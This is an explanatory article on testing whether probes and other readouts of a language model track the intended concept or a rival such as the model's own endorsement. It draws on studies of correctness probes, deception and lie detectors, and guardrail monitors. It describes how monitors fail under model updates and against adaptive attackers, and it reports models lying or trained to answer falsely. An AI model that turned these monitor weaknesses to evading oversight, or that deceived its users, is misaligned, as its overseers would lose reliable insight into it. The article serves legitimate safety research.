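# Detecting mismatch between a model's concept and the intended human concept

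## What a concept mismatch is and why it matters

A concept mismatch is a difference between what people mean by a concept and what an AI system, or a tool that reads the system, tracks instead. For example, a developer might train a small detector to pick out correct answers from a language model's internal state. The detector can pass its tests while picking out the answers that the model would affirm if someone asked "is that right?". These are usually the same answers, but they differ when the model is confidently wrong, so the detector misses the mistakes it was built to catch.

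Google DeepMind already uses detectors of this kind in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on the detectors' scores. The detectors read the internal state of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, for signs that a claim is false, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushed the model towards retractions and corrections that scored well. The paper reports 58% fewer hallucinations (invented facts). The trained model on its own accounts for 10 of those 58 points; the full figure also relies on running the detectors alongside the finished model to pick the best of 32 attempted repairs. If such a detector tracked what the model endorses rather than what is true, the training would reward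 whatever the model endorses, right or wrong.

### The basic terms

When a language model processes text, each layer of the network turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for some concept. For the simplest sort, a linear probe, the developer runs labelled examples through the model, collects the activations x for each one, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

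s(x) = w · x + b

comes out high for positive examples and low for negative ones. To get a decision out of the score, the developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags anything above it. Probes cost very little to run, because the model computes the activations anyway.

A *readout* is any procedure that yields a score or label for a concept, whether a probe, a behavioural test or the model's *self-report*. A self-report is what the model outputs when someone asks about its own state, judgement or behaviour.

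The *intended concept* is the human concept that the designer wants measured or pursued, with the cases it includes and excludes. The designer has to decide, for example, whether an answer counts as correct if it has the right number but the wrong unit, or if it was right until last year. A *rival concept* is a different concept that agrees with the intended one on most ordinary cases. If the intended concept is "this answer is correct", rivals include "the model endorses this answer" and "this answer reads like a textbook". A *conflict case* is an input that the two concepts label differently. If a model calculates 17 × 6 as 112 and affirms the result when asked, that answer is a conflict case because the model endorses it but it is wrong. A correct answer that the model rejects is also a conflict case.

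*Ground truth* is the most trustworthy label available for the intended concept, usually from careful human judgement or direct verification. A calculator can provide it for 17 × 6, but for a page about contract law somebody has to check each claim, which is slow and expensive. Developers therefore optimise or monitor a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for the concept. Prasad and colleagues used several proxies in sequence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, graded claims and repairs. The probes learned to imitate its grades at about a ninetieth of the cost per rewarded repair, and then supplied the reward. The team audited labels by hand, but its final evaluation reused the prompts and tools from data collection, so an error that the grader makes consistently could pass through every stage and be counted as success.

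The usual figure of merit for a probe is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC). It is the probability that the readout scores a random positive case above a random negative one:

AUROC = Pr[ s(positive) > s(negative) ], with ties counting one half.

A value of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the readout tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

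AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor flags requests that score above a threshold. If an update to the model raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, while a monitor with a fixed threshold would start flagging innocent requests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that checking the ranking misses most damaging updates, while checking the false-positive rate at the deployed threshold, on prompts known to be benign, detects most of them. Even without an update, a high AUROC can give a quite different impression from the results at a threshold. Prasad and colleagues' hallucination probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. In the running system, where the detectors also had to locate the claims themselves and read the trained model's activations, a fixed threshold caught 56% of hallucinations.

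### Three kinds of fault

A readout can part ways with the intended concept for three different reasons, and each one calls for its own repair.

A boundary fault occurs in the model when its internal concept covers different cases from the human one. For example, on questions about recent case law, the model might have no concept of "correct", only something like "matches what most documents state". A probe could read that concept perfectly and still mislabel every question on which most documents are out of date. Refitting the probe won't help, because the activations don't contain the distinction people care about. The developer needs to either train the model further or choose another target.

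In a readout fault, the model represents whether the answer is correct, but the probe detects endorsement instead, because endorsement was easier to read and fitted the labels almost as well. The fix is to train a better probe on labels that distinguish the two concepts.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that a probe can detect a concept well above chance even when none of its training images contain that concept. They worked with ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horseless images that this probe had wrongly flagged and used them as the positive examples for a second probe, whose training data contained no horses. When tested on the real objects, the probes trained on false alarms averaged 74% accuracy, compared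 with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for chance. The two kinds of probe also learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. By comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of the ordinary probes' accuracy seems to come from detecting what usually surrounds the object.

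The 74% figure comes from an image network with a hundred training images per probe, so it should not be applied to language models, although the mechanism does apply to them. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found that probes fitted to correctness labels often follow the model's endorsement when the two conflict.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that a concept is easy to spot as missing from the activations, or as unreachable by a linear probe, because the probe's accuracy collapses. This is true when the concept is missing outright, but accuracy does not collapse when the model's boundary differs from the human one in one case in twenty. In an ordinary test, that mismatch looks just like a readout fault.

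In a selection fault, the readout works on ordinary inputs but fails on the ones that optimisation selects. The optimiser may be an attacker who rewrites a request until the monitor no longer flags it, a training run that reinforces high-scoring outputs, or *best-of-n selection*, which means generating n outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. All three expose the readout's errors far more often than random sampling would, and the gap between proxy and ground truth can grow as the selection gets stronger.

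Unfamiliar inputs cause errors even when nobody is searching for weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones, and they largely fixed this with new probe designs. However, the same techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Prasad and colleagues guarded against the training version of the problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could then raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. This worked over their 360 training steps, but they think it plausible that further optimisation would change that.

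### Why ordinary accuracy misses a readout fault

A probe can track the wrong concept and still score very well, as this example with invented numbers shows. A developer has 1,000 answers from a model, each with a reliable label, and they divide as follows.

| Invented counts | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 680 | 20 |
| Answer is wrong | 30 | 270 |

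Correctness and endorsement agree on 950 of the 1,000 answers. A readout that follows endorsement perfectly and carries no other information about correctness gets those 950 right and the other 50 wrong. It therefore scores 95% on ordinary data and 0% on conflict cases.

The AUROC is also high. The readout gives a high score to 680 of the 700 correct answers (97%) and to 30 of the 300 wrong ones (10%). For a yes/no readout, the AUROC is the average of 0.97 and 0.90, about 0.94. On the conflict cases alone it is 0, because every wrong answer there outranks every correct one. The validation figure for Prasad and colleagues' hallucination probe happens to be 0.94 too. The example shows that this figure alone cannot rule out a rival concept, but it is not evidence against their probe.

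A cruder readout that tracks correctness but errs on a random 7% of answers of every kind would score 93% on both ordinary data and conflict cases. A developer who compares the two readouts on ordinary data will discard the one that tracks correctness and keep the one that tracks endorsement.

The developer has too few conflict cases. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, because it would only measure more precisely the 95% figure, which was already accurate. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about ten conflict cases, few enough to be mistaken for labelling noise. The shortage also affects fitting the probe, because only 50 of the 1,000 labelled answers penalise a probe for learning endorsement.

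The 95% will also change once someone optimises against the readout, because it describes the answers this model gave before training. A reward for endorsement can rise because the model gives better answers, or because answers move from the "wrong, rejected" cell of the table to the "wrong, endorsed" one, in which case the model has only become surer of its mistakes.

### Pointing an AI at a concept inside it

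So far, the internal concept has been used for measurement or as a training signal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), makes a more ambitious proposal to use it as the system's goal. Researchers would first find the AI's internal concept for what people want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. They would then find the part of the system that searches for plans and rewire it to target that concept.

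The proposal assumes that the system contains the concept and a search process general enough to accept a new target. A commenter under the post doubted the second assumption. Search takes a lot of compute, so a trained model may weigh only a few plans. The plan it chooses would then depend mostly on how it generates those candidates, which the rewiring might not change.

Wentworth also acknowledges that developers will probably have to compose the target in the AI's internal language rather than find it as a single ready-made concept. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in that language than "human values". If developers aim a superintelligence at a target that is not quite right, he writes, it is "game over". Under this proposal, the system would pursue the mismatched concept, whereas the same mismatch in a monitor would cause a measurement error.

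Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a reason to expect a model to contain human concepts at all. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth hypothesizes that, for most of the physical world, the information about a thing that matters at a distance similarly fits into a summary far smaller than a full description of the thing. Under this hypothesis, everyday human concepts are such summaries, and many kinds of learner, including neural networks, will arrive at roughly the same ones because the summaries depend more on the world than on the learner. Wentworth is more confident of this for the things people care about, such as trees and other people, than for human values themselves, which differ a lot between cultures.

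Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects AI to be "utterly alien on a staggering scale", as quoted in Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). The post considers what would follow if a faithful translation of "human" into the AI's concepts were extremely long, so that any manageable translation was an approximation. The approximation may work well enough in ordinary circumstances. But a very powerful system that optimises for keeping "humans" around will settle on whatever most easily satisfies its own version of the concept, and that may be nothing people would recognise as human. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right about this.

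Yudkowsky's comment under the post is more graded than the quotation. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects a worse match for concepts about actions and what they make possible, and a still worse one for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, an AI that has nothing like effort may have no notion of "easy to understand", though he allows that a mapping might be found even there. He considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's readiness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

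Separately, he doubts whether machine learning can robustly point an AI in any intended direction, even with a good translation, and he guesses that more of the disagreement is about this. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to manage that either. Their dispute about concepts is therefore narrower than it first looks, and more testable.

### What each view predicts

Both men expect reasonable agreement on "tree" or "electron" for ordinary inputs, so a test that finds it settles nothing between them.

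If Wentworth is right, careful testing of a capable model should reveal mostly readout faults, meaning that the human concept is in the activations and a better probe, fitted to enough conflict cases, will find it. The concept's boundary should be in about the same place in models with different architectures, and the match should hold even after a thorough search for counterexamples.

If Yudkowsky is right, mismatches should be rare for physical concepts such as "electron", more common for concepts about action, and worst for reflective concepts. Better probes would not remove these mismatches, because the fault would be in the boundary of the model's concept. Concepts that agree on ordinary cases would also diverge as optimisation grew stronger. "This sum is correct" is presumably closer to the physical concepts and "this explanation is easy to follow" closer to the reflective ones, so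 a good result for the first is little evidence of a good result for the second.

Other writers take intermediate positions. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that even under a weak form of natural abstraction, the matching concepts could exist but be very fuzzy. A test's scores would then change gradually across borderline cases, with no clear cutoff. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the likelihood of alien concepts depends on the subject. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs or tables, there is little reason for those concepts to become alien as it improves. Alien concepts are very likely in theoretical physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own, and likely in specialised domains, where concepts such as that of a pawn in chess exist only because somebody needed them for a purpose.

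A clean match between a current model's concept and the human one would count against the strong form of Yudkowsky's claim, because the passage Wentworth quotes mentions GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It would leave open the forecast that concepts grow more alien as systems grow more capable.

### The checks, in working order

1. Write down the intended concept and its rivals, and build conflict cases that separate them.
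2. Score those cases with a probe, a behavioural test and the model's self-report, and see where the three differ.
3. Compare how the model relates the concept to its neighbours with how people do.
4. Search for new inputs on which the readouts disagree.
5. Have people check the highest-scoring examples, where selection does its damage.
6. Keep some probes out of training. A *held-out probe* gives no signal to training and serves only to check the trained model, so the developer has to set it aside before training starts. A *retrained probe* is one that the developer fits afresh to the model's activations afterwards.
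7. Track the gap between proxy and ground truth while optimisation runs.
8. Where a gap appears, find out whether the model, the readout or the human label is wrong.

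## List the rival concepts and build cases that separate them

To begin this check, the developer writes down what counts as a positive case and what doesn't. They should settle the awkward cases first, because those are mostly where a rival concept will differ from the intended one.

In tests of deception probes, these rules determine whether a detection counts as correct. *Position* (2026), which criticises research on human-like misbehaviour in AI for resting on weak evidence, tested probes on falsehoods that involve no intent to deceive. Its cases include sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", a translator rendering somebody else's lie, and a "medieval peasant" character with a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs. The paper labels all of these honest, so any detection is a false positive, and the false-positive rates were often high. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski,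 Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a model as lying whenever it contradicts what it asserts in its default role as a helpful assistant. They apply this rule even when the model is playing a medieval physician, because the user is misinformed either way. A probe that flags the medieval character is therefore wrong under the first rule and right under the second. Either rule is defensible, but a developer can't interpret the result without picking one.

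The rules for "this answer is correct" also have to cover questions with more than one right answer. Lu asked models who played a given character in a given film. For 159 of the questions, the source data listed more than one actor, but a response counted as correct only if it contained the name in that question's record. Removing those questions changed none of Lu's eight main results by more than 0.03.

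Labelling errors can do more damage among the conflict cases, because they collect there. In the previous section's invented table, the model endorses 680 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. If the answer key marks 2% of those correct answers as wrong, about 14 of them join the 30, and nearly a third of the apparent "wrong but endorsed" cases are actually right answers. Somebody should recheck every conflict case by hand, even if the other labels get only a spot check.

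### Which rivals to list

A rival concept belongs on the list if it would have produced the same labels on the training data, so we can look for rivals by examining how that data was made.

Jayabahu (2026) studied the extreme case with a small game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, and the user then claims to be an ally or an opponent. The model should tell an ally the true bit and an opponent the opposite bit. On every ally trial, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on ally trials gets identical labels under either concept. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

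On opponent trials the two labels are opposites, which ties their scores together:

AUROC(rival concept) = 1 − AUROC(intended concept)

This holds for any set of conflict cases with yes/no labels. A readout of the rival concept would score far below 0.5 on such cases, so a score that low doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely on every opponent trial. A probe fitted on ally trials then scored 0.006 on opponent trials, which looks as if the model was hiding the truth. But a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison isn't quite even. The prompt also includes the bit explicitly, so the probe may be detecting a leftover copy of it.

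Ordinary validation did not reveal any of this. In a run with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same opponent trials.

### Crossing correctness with endorsement

Crossing the intended concept with one rival gives four cells. Lu did this for correctness and the model's judgement of its own answer:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
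|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

B and C hold the conflict cases. Lu sampled eight answers per question from each model, kept the questions that yielded at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct and converted the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a score p between 0 and 1. Lu kept a pair only if the model either endorsed (p ≥ 0.7) or rejected (p ≤ 0.3) each answer. The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the follow-up question appears, so a probe can't simply read the model's reply to that question.

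In one of Lu's cases, the model answered 14 × 14 with 197. The right answer is 196, so the case belongs in the bottom row. The model's p was 0.86, which puts the case in the left column, in cell C. A correctness probe should score this 197 below the answers in B, such as a 196 that the model rejected, while an endorsement probe should score it above them.

Lu built the probes from average activations. If μ_A is the average activation in cell A, and so on, the usual contrast between clear successes and clear failures is

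W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

Both correctness and endorsement change between A and D, so this direction mixes the two. Lu separates them as follows:

W_judgement = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_correct = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_judgement compares answers the model endorsed with answers it rejected, among answers of the same correctness. W_correct compares right answers with wrong ones, among answers that got the same verdict from the model. The two add up to W_mix.

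The mixed direction can go wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a correct answer moves the activations by +1 along one axis and a wrong answer by −1, while endorsement moves them by +2 along a perpendicular axis and rejection by −2. W_mix then gives A a score of 10, C a score of 6, B −6 and D −10. The probe separates A from D perfectly, but it ranks the wrong answers that were endorsed (C) above the correct answers that were rejected (B). This happens whenever endorsement affects the activations more than correctness does.

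### What Lu found

Lu tested four models on maths problems and film casts. Directions fitted on one subject were applied unchanged to the conflict cases from the other. Each set of conflict cases contained between 249 and 2,146 answers. The last column of the table below gives results for a simple correctness probe, the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, fitted without endorsement labels. All figures in the table are AUROCs averaged over the middle-to-late layers.

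| Model | Fitted on → tested on | W_judgement ranks endorsed answers higher | W_correct ranks correct answers higher | Plain probe ranks wrong, endorsed answers higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
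| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

If correctness carried over between subjects, W_correct would score above 0.5 and the plain probe below it, but neither happens in any row. The same pattern appeared on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, although Lu fitted nothing on either dataset. Across 16 such tests, W_judgement scored between 0.544 and 0.823, and W_correct between 0.206 and 0.487.

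Lu also tested several simpler explanations. Endorsed answers might be more probable or longer text, but the gap between the two directions remained in all eight cross-subject tests after Lu corrected for both. Shuffled labels and random directions didn't reproduce the gap. It also doesn't depend on the word "Yes". When the models gave their verdicts on the multiple-choice answers as X or Y, with the meanings swapped halfway, the gap stayed positive in all 16 tests, though four were too imprecise to exclude zero.

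W_correct showed a sign of a usable correctness signal in only one of the eight within-subject tests. Fitted on maths with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.693 on the conflict cases among unseen maths questions. It scored below 0.5 in the other seven tests.

These models may still carry information about correctness beyond their own verdict. Lu's directions are differences between averages, and a probe trained on many conflict cases might find more. The confidence filter matters too, because an internal trace of the error seems unlikely when the model endorses the answer at 0.86. The study therefore can't separate a readout fault from a boundary fault. It also covers no model above 14 billion parameters and doesn't estimate how often confident conflicts occur in ordinary use. It does show that correctness labels alone aren't enough to produce a correctness probe.

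In a related experiment, *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a truthfulness probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answer in a conversation, freezes the probe, and follows its score after the user speaks again. The score moves with the answer the model keeps.

### Lies told and lies requested

Researchers usually collect lies for training deception probes by instructing a model to lie, so the labels fit "the prompt asks for a lie" as well as they fit "the model is lying". Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, examined this rival concept and a cruder one, writing style, on four sizes of Gemma 3.

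The training data came from 1,000 factual questions, each answered twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to give a false answer. On clean test data the probes scored at least 0.998. Kumar then added a line to the prompt asking for a style such as pirate talk, slang or sarcasm. Averaged over eight styles, AUROC fell to 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485, about chance, at 27 billion.

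Adding four of the styles to the training data seemed to fix this. The new probes averaged 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.983 at 27 billion on the four styles left out of their training data. Kumar concludes that the collapse of the larger models' probes was due entirely to narrow training data.

The figures support a weaker claim, that varied training data helps but most of the recovery came with a change of layer. For this experiment on the 27-billion-parameter model, Kumar used layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Training on the extra styles added another 0.06.

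The instruction to lie was a stronger rival than style. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model was told to lie but its response still contained the right answer. The probes scored these conflict cases just like successful lies. At 27 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.998 for the conflict cases and 1.000 for the successful lies. Such a probe could still flag a model that has been told to deceive, but it doesn't show whether the model actually deceived anyone.

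Kumar's check for a successful lie was rough, though. It searched the response for the reference answer as a string, so it counted a response that set *South Pacific* in "World War II" as a lie when the reference answer was "WWII".

The opposite conflict cell holds lies that the model was not instructed to tell. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) evaluates a lie detector with an overall AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses in the smaller model's test set were uninstructed, and only 122 of 2,928 in the larger model's. On those responses the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and the version of the detector, while on instructed lies it was between 0.90 and 1.00. There were too few uninstructed lies to lower the overall AUROC much.

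### How many conflict cases

The developer should therefore report conflict cases separately. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do something similar for images, reporting normal accuracy alongside a "hard accuracy" for groups without the usual background, such as horses away from pastures.

The smaller of the two conflict cells limits the precision. For a readout that does no better than chance, with m independent cases in one cell and n in the other, the standard error of the AUROC is

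SE = √[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

and about 95% of results fall within two standard errors of 0.5. That means ±0.11 with 50 cases in each cell, ±0.08 with 100 and ±0.06 with 200. Piling more cases into one cell barely helps. With 4 cases in one and 857 in the other, the range is still about ±0.28. Lu had exactly that split in one of the MMLU tests with X and Y verdicts, where the 95% interval for W_judgement ran from 0.50 to 0.98 in one of the two transfers.

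A hundred cases per cell are usually enough to distinguish a readout that clearly follows the intended concept from one that clearly follows the rival. A weak preference, such as the 0.572 in Lu's table, takes about 250 per cell to detect reliably. Several answers to the same question provide less evidence than the same number of separate cases because their errors tend to be correlated, so Lu resamples whole questions when estimating error. If conflict cases are used to fit a probe, the developer needs a separate set to test it.

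Getting these numbers by random sampling takes a lot of labeling. In the invented table of 1,000 answers, only 20 were correct but rejected, so collecting 100 such cases would take about 5,000 careful labels. It takes less work to collect the model's verdicts first, which requires almost no effort, and then have people check the rejected answers. Of those, 20 in 290 are correct, so finding 100 takes about 1,450 checks. Finding 100 wrong answers among the endorsed ones would take roughly another 2,400 checks.

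Lu's method of drawing eight answers and keeping the questions with mixed results finds conflicts faster. For Llama-3.1-8B on film casts, 2,146 of the 5,560 retained answers were conflict cases. A set selected this way gives no estimate of how common conflicts are in practice. (Automated search, a later check, can find still more.)

### When the cases have to be constructed

Some rivals hardly ever depart from the intended concept in natural data. Von Klinski and colleagues constructed conflict cases for three rivals of truth:

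- **Likelihood.** True answers are usually the more probable text. Here the prompt contains earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer the likelier continuation.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt assigns the model a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't require her to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer breaks the format, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

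They ran earlier probes and their own new probe on these cases. The table gives some of the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
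| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple statements plus instructed wrong answers (the new probe) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe would look excellent if we tested it against only the first two rivals. But on the compliance cases, it usually scores a wrong answer in the requested brackets above a correct answer that breaks the format.

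To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions on which the prompt demands the wrong answer. They supplied both the right and the wrong answer and labelled each by its truth. As they point out, the perfect scores are expected because they designed the training data to separate truth from these rivals. Their test with false personas is better evidence, since the training data included no such personas. When true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 and the probe in the first row scored 0.885.

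Constructed cases can introduce new rival concepts. If every false answer follows an instruction to lie and every true one follows a neutral prompt, a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.901 when the persona prompt revealed the label and 0.328 when both answers had the same persona prompt. Jayabahu's paired trials differ only in the word for the user's role, and the game draws new letters to stand for 0 and 1 on every trial, so a fixed letter can't reveal the answer.

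It also helps to vary one rival concept at a time. In the shared-persona test, the true answer is both less likely and less compliant, so if the probe fails, we can't tell whether it follows likelihood or compliance.

An inserted answer may also be one the model would never write. Lu inserted the answer letters for MMLU and TruthfulQA, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for answers that the models write freely on those questions. A few dozen held-out natural conflict cases give a rough check on whether the constructed cases behave like natural ones.

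### Rivals that nobody listed

On Gemma 4, a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' constructed tests, but it scored 0.171 on the shared-persona test. The probe is probably detecting another rival concept that the researchers haven't identified.

A probe trained on conflict cases can fail in the same way on new material. Jayabahu took probes fitted on both ally and opponent trials and tested them on a version of the game in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. The probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000.

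When a probe passes, the developer should therefore record which rival concept it was tested against and on what material, for example "follows correctness rather than endorsement on maths answers". If the developer later uses the probe on legal questions, or somebody thinks of another rival, the new combination needs its own conflict cases.

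## Compare what probes, behaviour and self-report say

Comparing readouts doesn't require reliable labels, which conflict cases need and most of a monitor's inputs lack. The developer takes several readouts of the same concept on the same inputs and counts how often they differ. When two yes/no readouts differ, at least one is wrong. The comparison can cover thousands of answers, including those on legal questions or other material for which nobody has built conflict cases.

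### Taking the readouts separately

In Lu's study, a model answered 14 × 14 with 197. The probe scores the activations at the last token of that answer. For the self-report, the developer asks the model whether the answer is correct. For a behavioural test, the developer can set a task that depends on the answer, such as pricing the tiles for a 14-by-14 floor at £2 each. A total of £394 means the model relied on 197, and £392 means it worked out the right number. Asking the model "Would you bet on that answer?" only produces another self-report, because no bet takes place.

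The order of the steps matters. The developer first lets the model answer and saves the activations, then makes two copies of the conversation, asking the self-report question in one and giving the tile task in the other. The developer adds nothing from either copy to the original conversation.

In a standard language model, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token. A question asked after the answer therefore can't change the activations at the answer, but it can change everything that follows the question. This means one readout can affect another if the developer takes the probe score after the question, or leaves the question in the conversation while collecting further answers.

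Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Don't Ask*. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations, and at every turn the researchers asked it for a rating from 0 to 9, for example of how happy it was. They deleted the question and the rating before the conversation continued. They recorded the probe score over the response before the question, and again where the rating begins. As a control, they recorded it at the start of the model's next ordinary reply.

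Compared with that control, the rating question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far, so a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing a neutral topic. The probe scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the score after the rating question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the control.

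The ratings fitted the probe score taken after the question much better than the one taken before it. Where rating and probe had a clear positive association, the earlier score explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings and the later score explained 13.6%. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because the later score comes from the same computation that produces the rating. A developer who had only the later score would see nearly seven times as much agreement as the ratings had with the state before the question.

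The calculations below also require yes/no labels, so the developer must set a threshold for each readout in advance, using separate data. If the probe labels 70% of answers as correct and the self-report labels 90% as correct, the two will disagree on at least 20% of answers even if they track the same concept.

### What disagreement proves

Let *a* be the share of inputs on which the probe is wrong, *b* the share on which the self-report is wrong, and *c* the share on which both are wrong. They disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. The probe alone is wrong on a − c of the inputs and the self-report alone on b − c, so the disagreement rate is

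d = (a − c) + (b − c) = a + b − 2c

When two readouts give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. If they differ on 18% of answers, their error rates total at least 18%, and at least one readout is wrong on 9% or more. This holds however their errors are related, but it doesn't show which readout is wrong.

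Labels for one readout also limit the error rate of the other. Because c can't exceed a or b,

|a − d| ≤ b ≤ a + d

Suppose careful checks show that the self-report is wrong on 5% of answers, and the probe differs from the self-report on 18% of answers. The probe's error rate is then between 13% and 23%.

### Recovering error rates from agreement

If the two readouts make independent errors, they are both wrong on c = ab of the inputs. Substituting this gives d = a + b − 2ab, which rearranges to

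1 − 2d = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b)

The quantity 1 − 2a is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for a coin toss. With two readouts, there is one equation for two unknown error rates. A third readout, such as a behavioural test with error rate *e*, brings the total to three equations for three unknowns. The solution for the probe is

(1 − 2a)² = (1 − 2d_ab)(1 − 2d_ae) / (1 − 2d_be)

where d_ab is the disagreement rate between the probe and the self-report, and so on.

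In an invented example, the probe and the self-report differ on 18% of answers, and each differs from the behavioural test on 26%. If d is the share of answers on which two methods differ, 1 − 2d is 0.64 for the probe and self-report and 0.48 for each of the other two pairs.

- **Probe:** 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so the error rate is 0.10.
- **Self-report:** the calculation is the same, so the error rate is 0.10.
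- **Behavioural test:** 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.36. The square root is 0.6, so the error rate is 0.20.

With 400 answers, sampling error alone would put a margin of roughly ±5 percentage points on each estimate.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived this solution from agreement rates (1 − d in the notation used here) in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces the general idea of estimating raters' errors without an answer key back at least to Dawid and Skene in 1979. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) notes that, with two categories, Dawid and Skene's model reduces to one that Hui and Walter described in 1980.

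The square root also has a negative solution. Error rates of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80 would produce the same disagreements as 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, so the method works only if we assume that the readouts do better than chance. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proves a matching result for repeated yes/no judgements of the same item. Its model needs at least three judgements per item, plus a better-than-chance condition to rule out the solution with flipped error rates.

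Conflict cases can violate that condition. Three readouts that mostly follow endorsement might each be wrong on 90% of the conflict cases. If their errors were otherwise independent, the formula would give each an error rate of 10%. The developer should therefore use the formula only on ordinary inputs.

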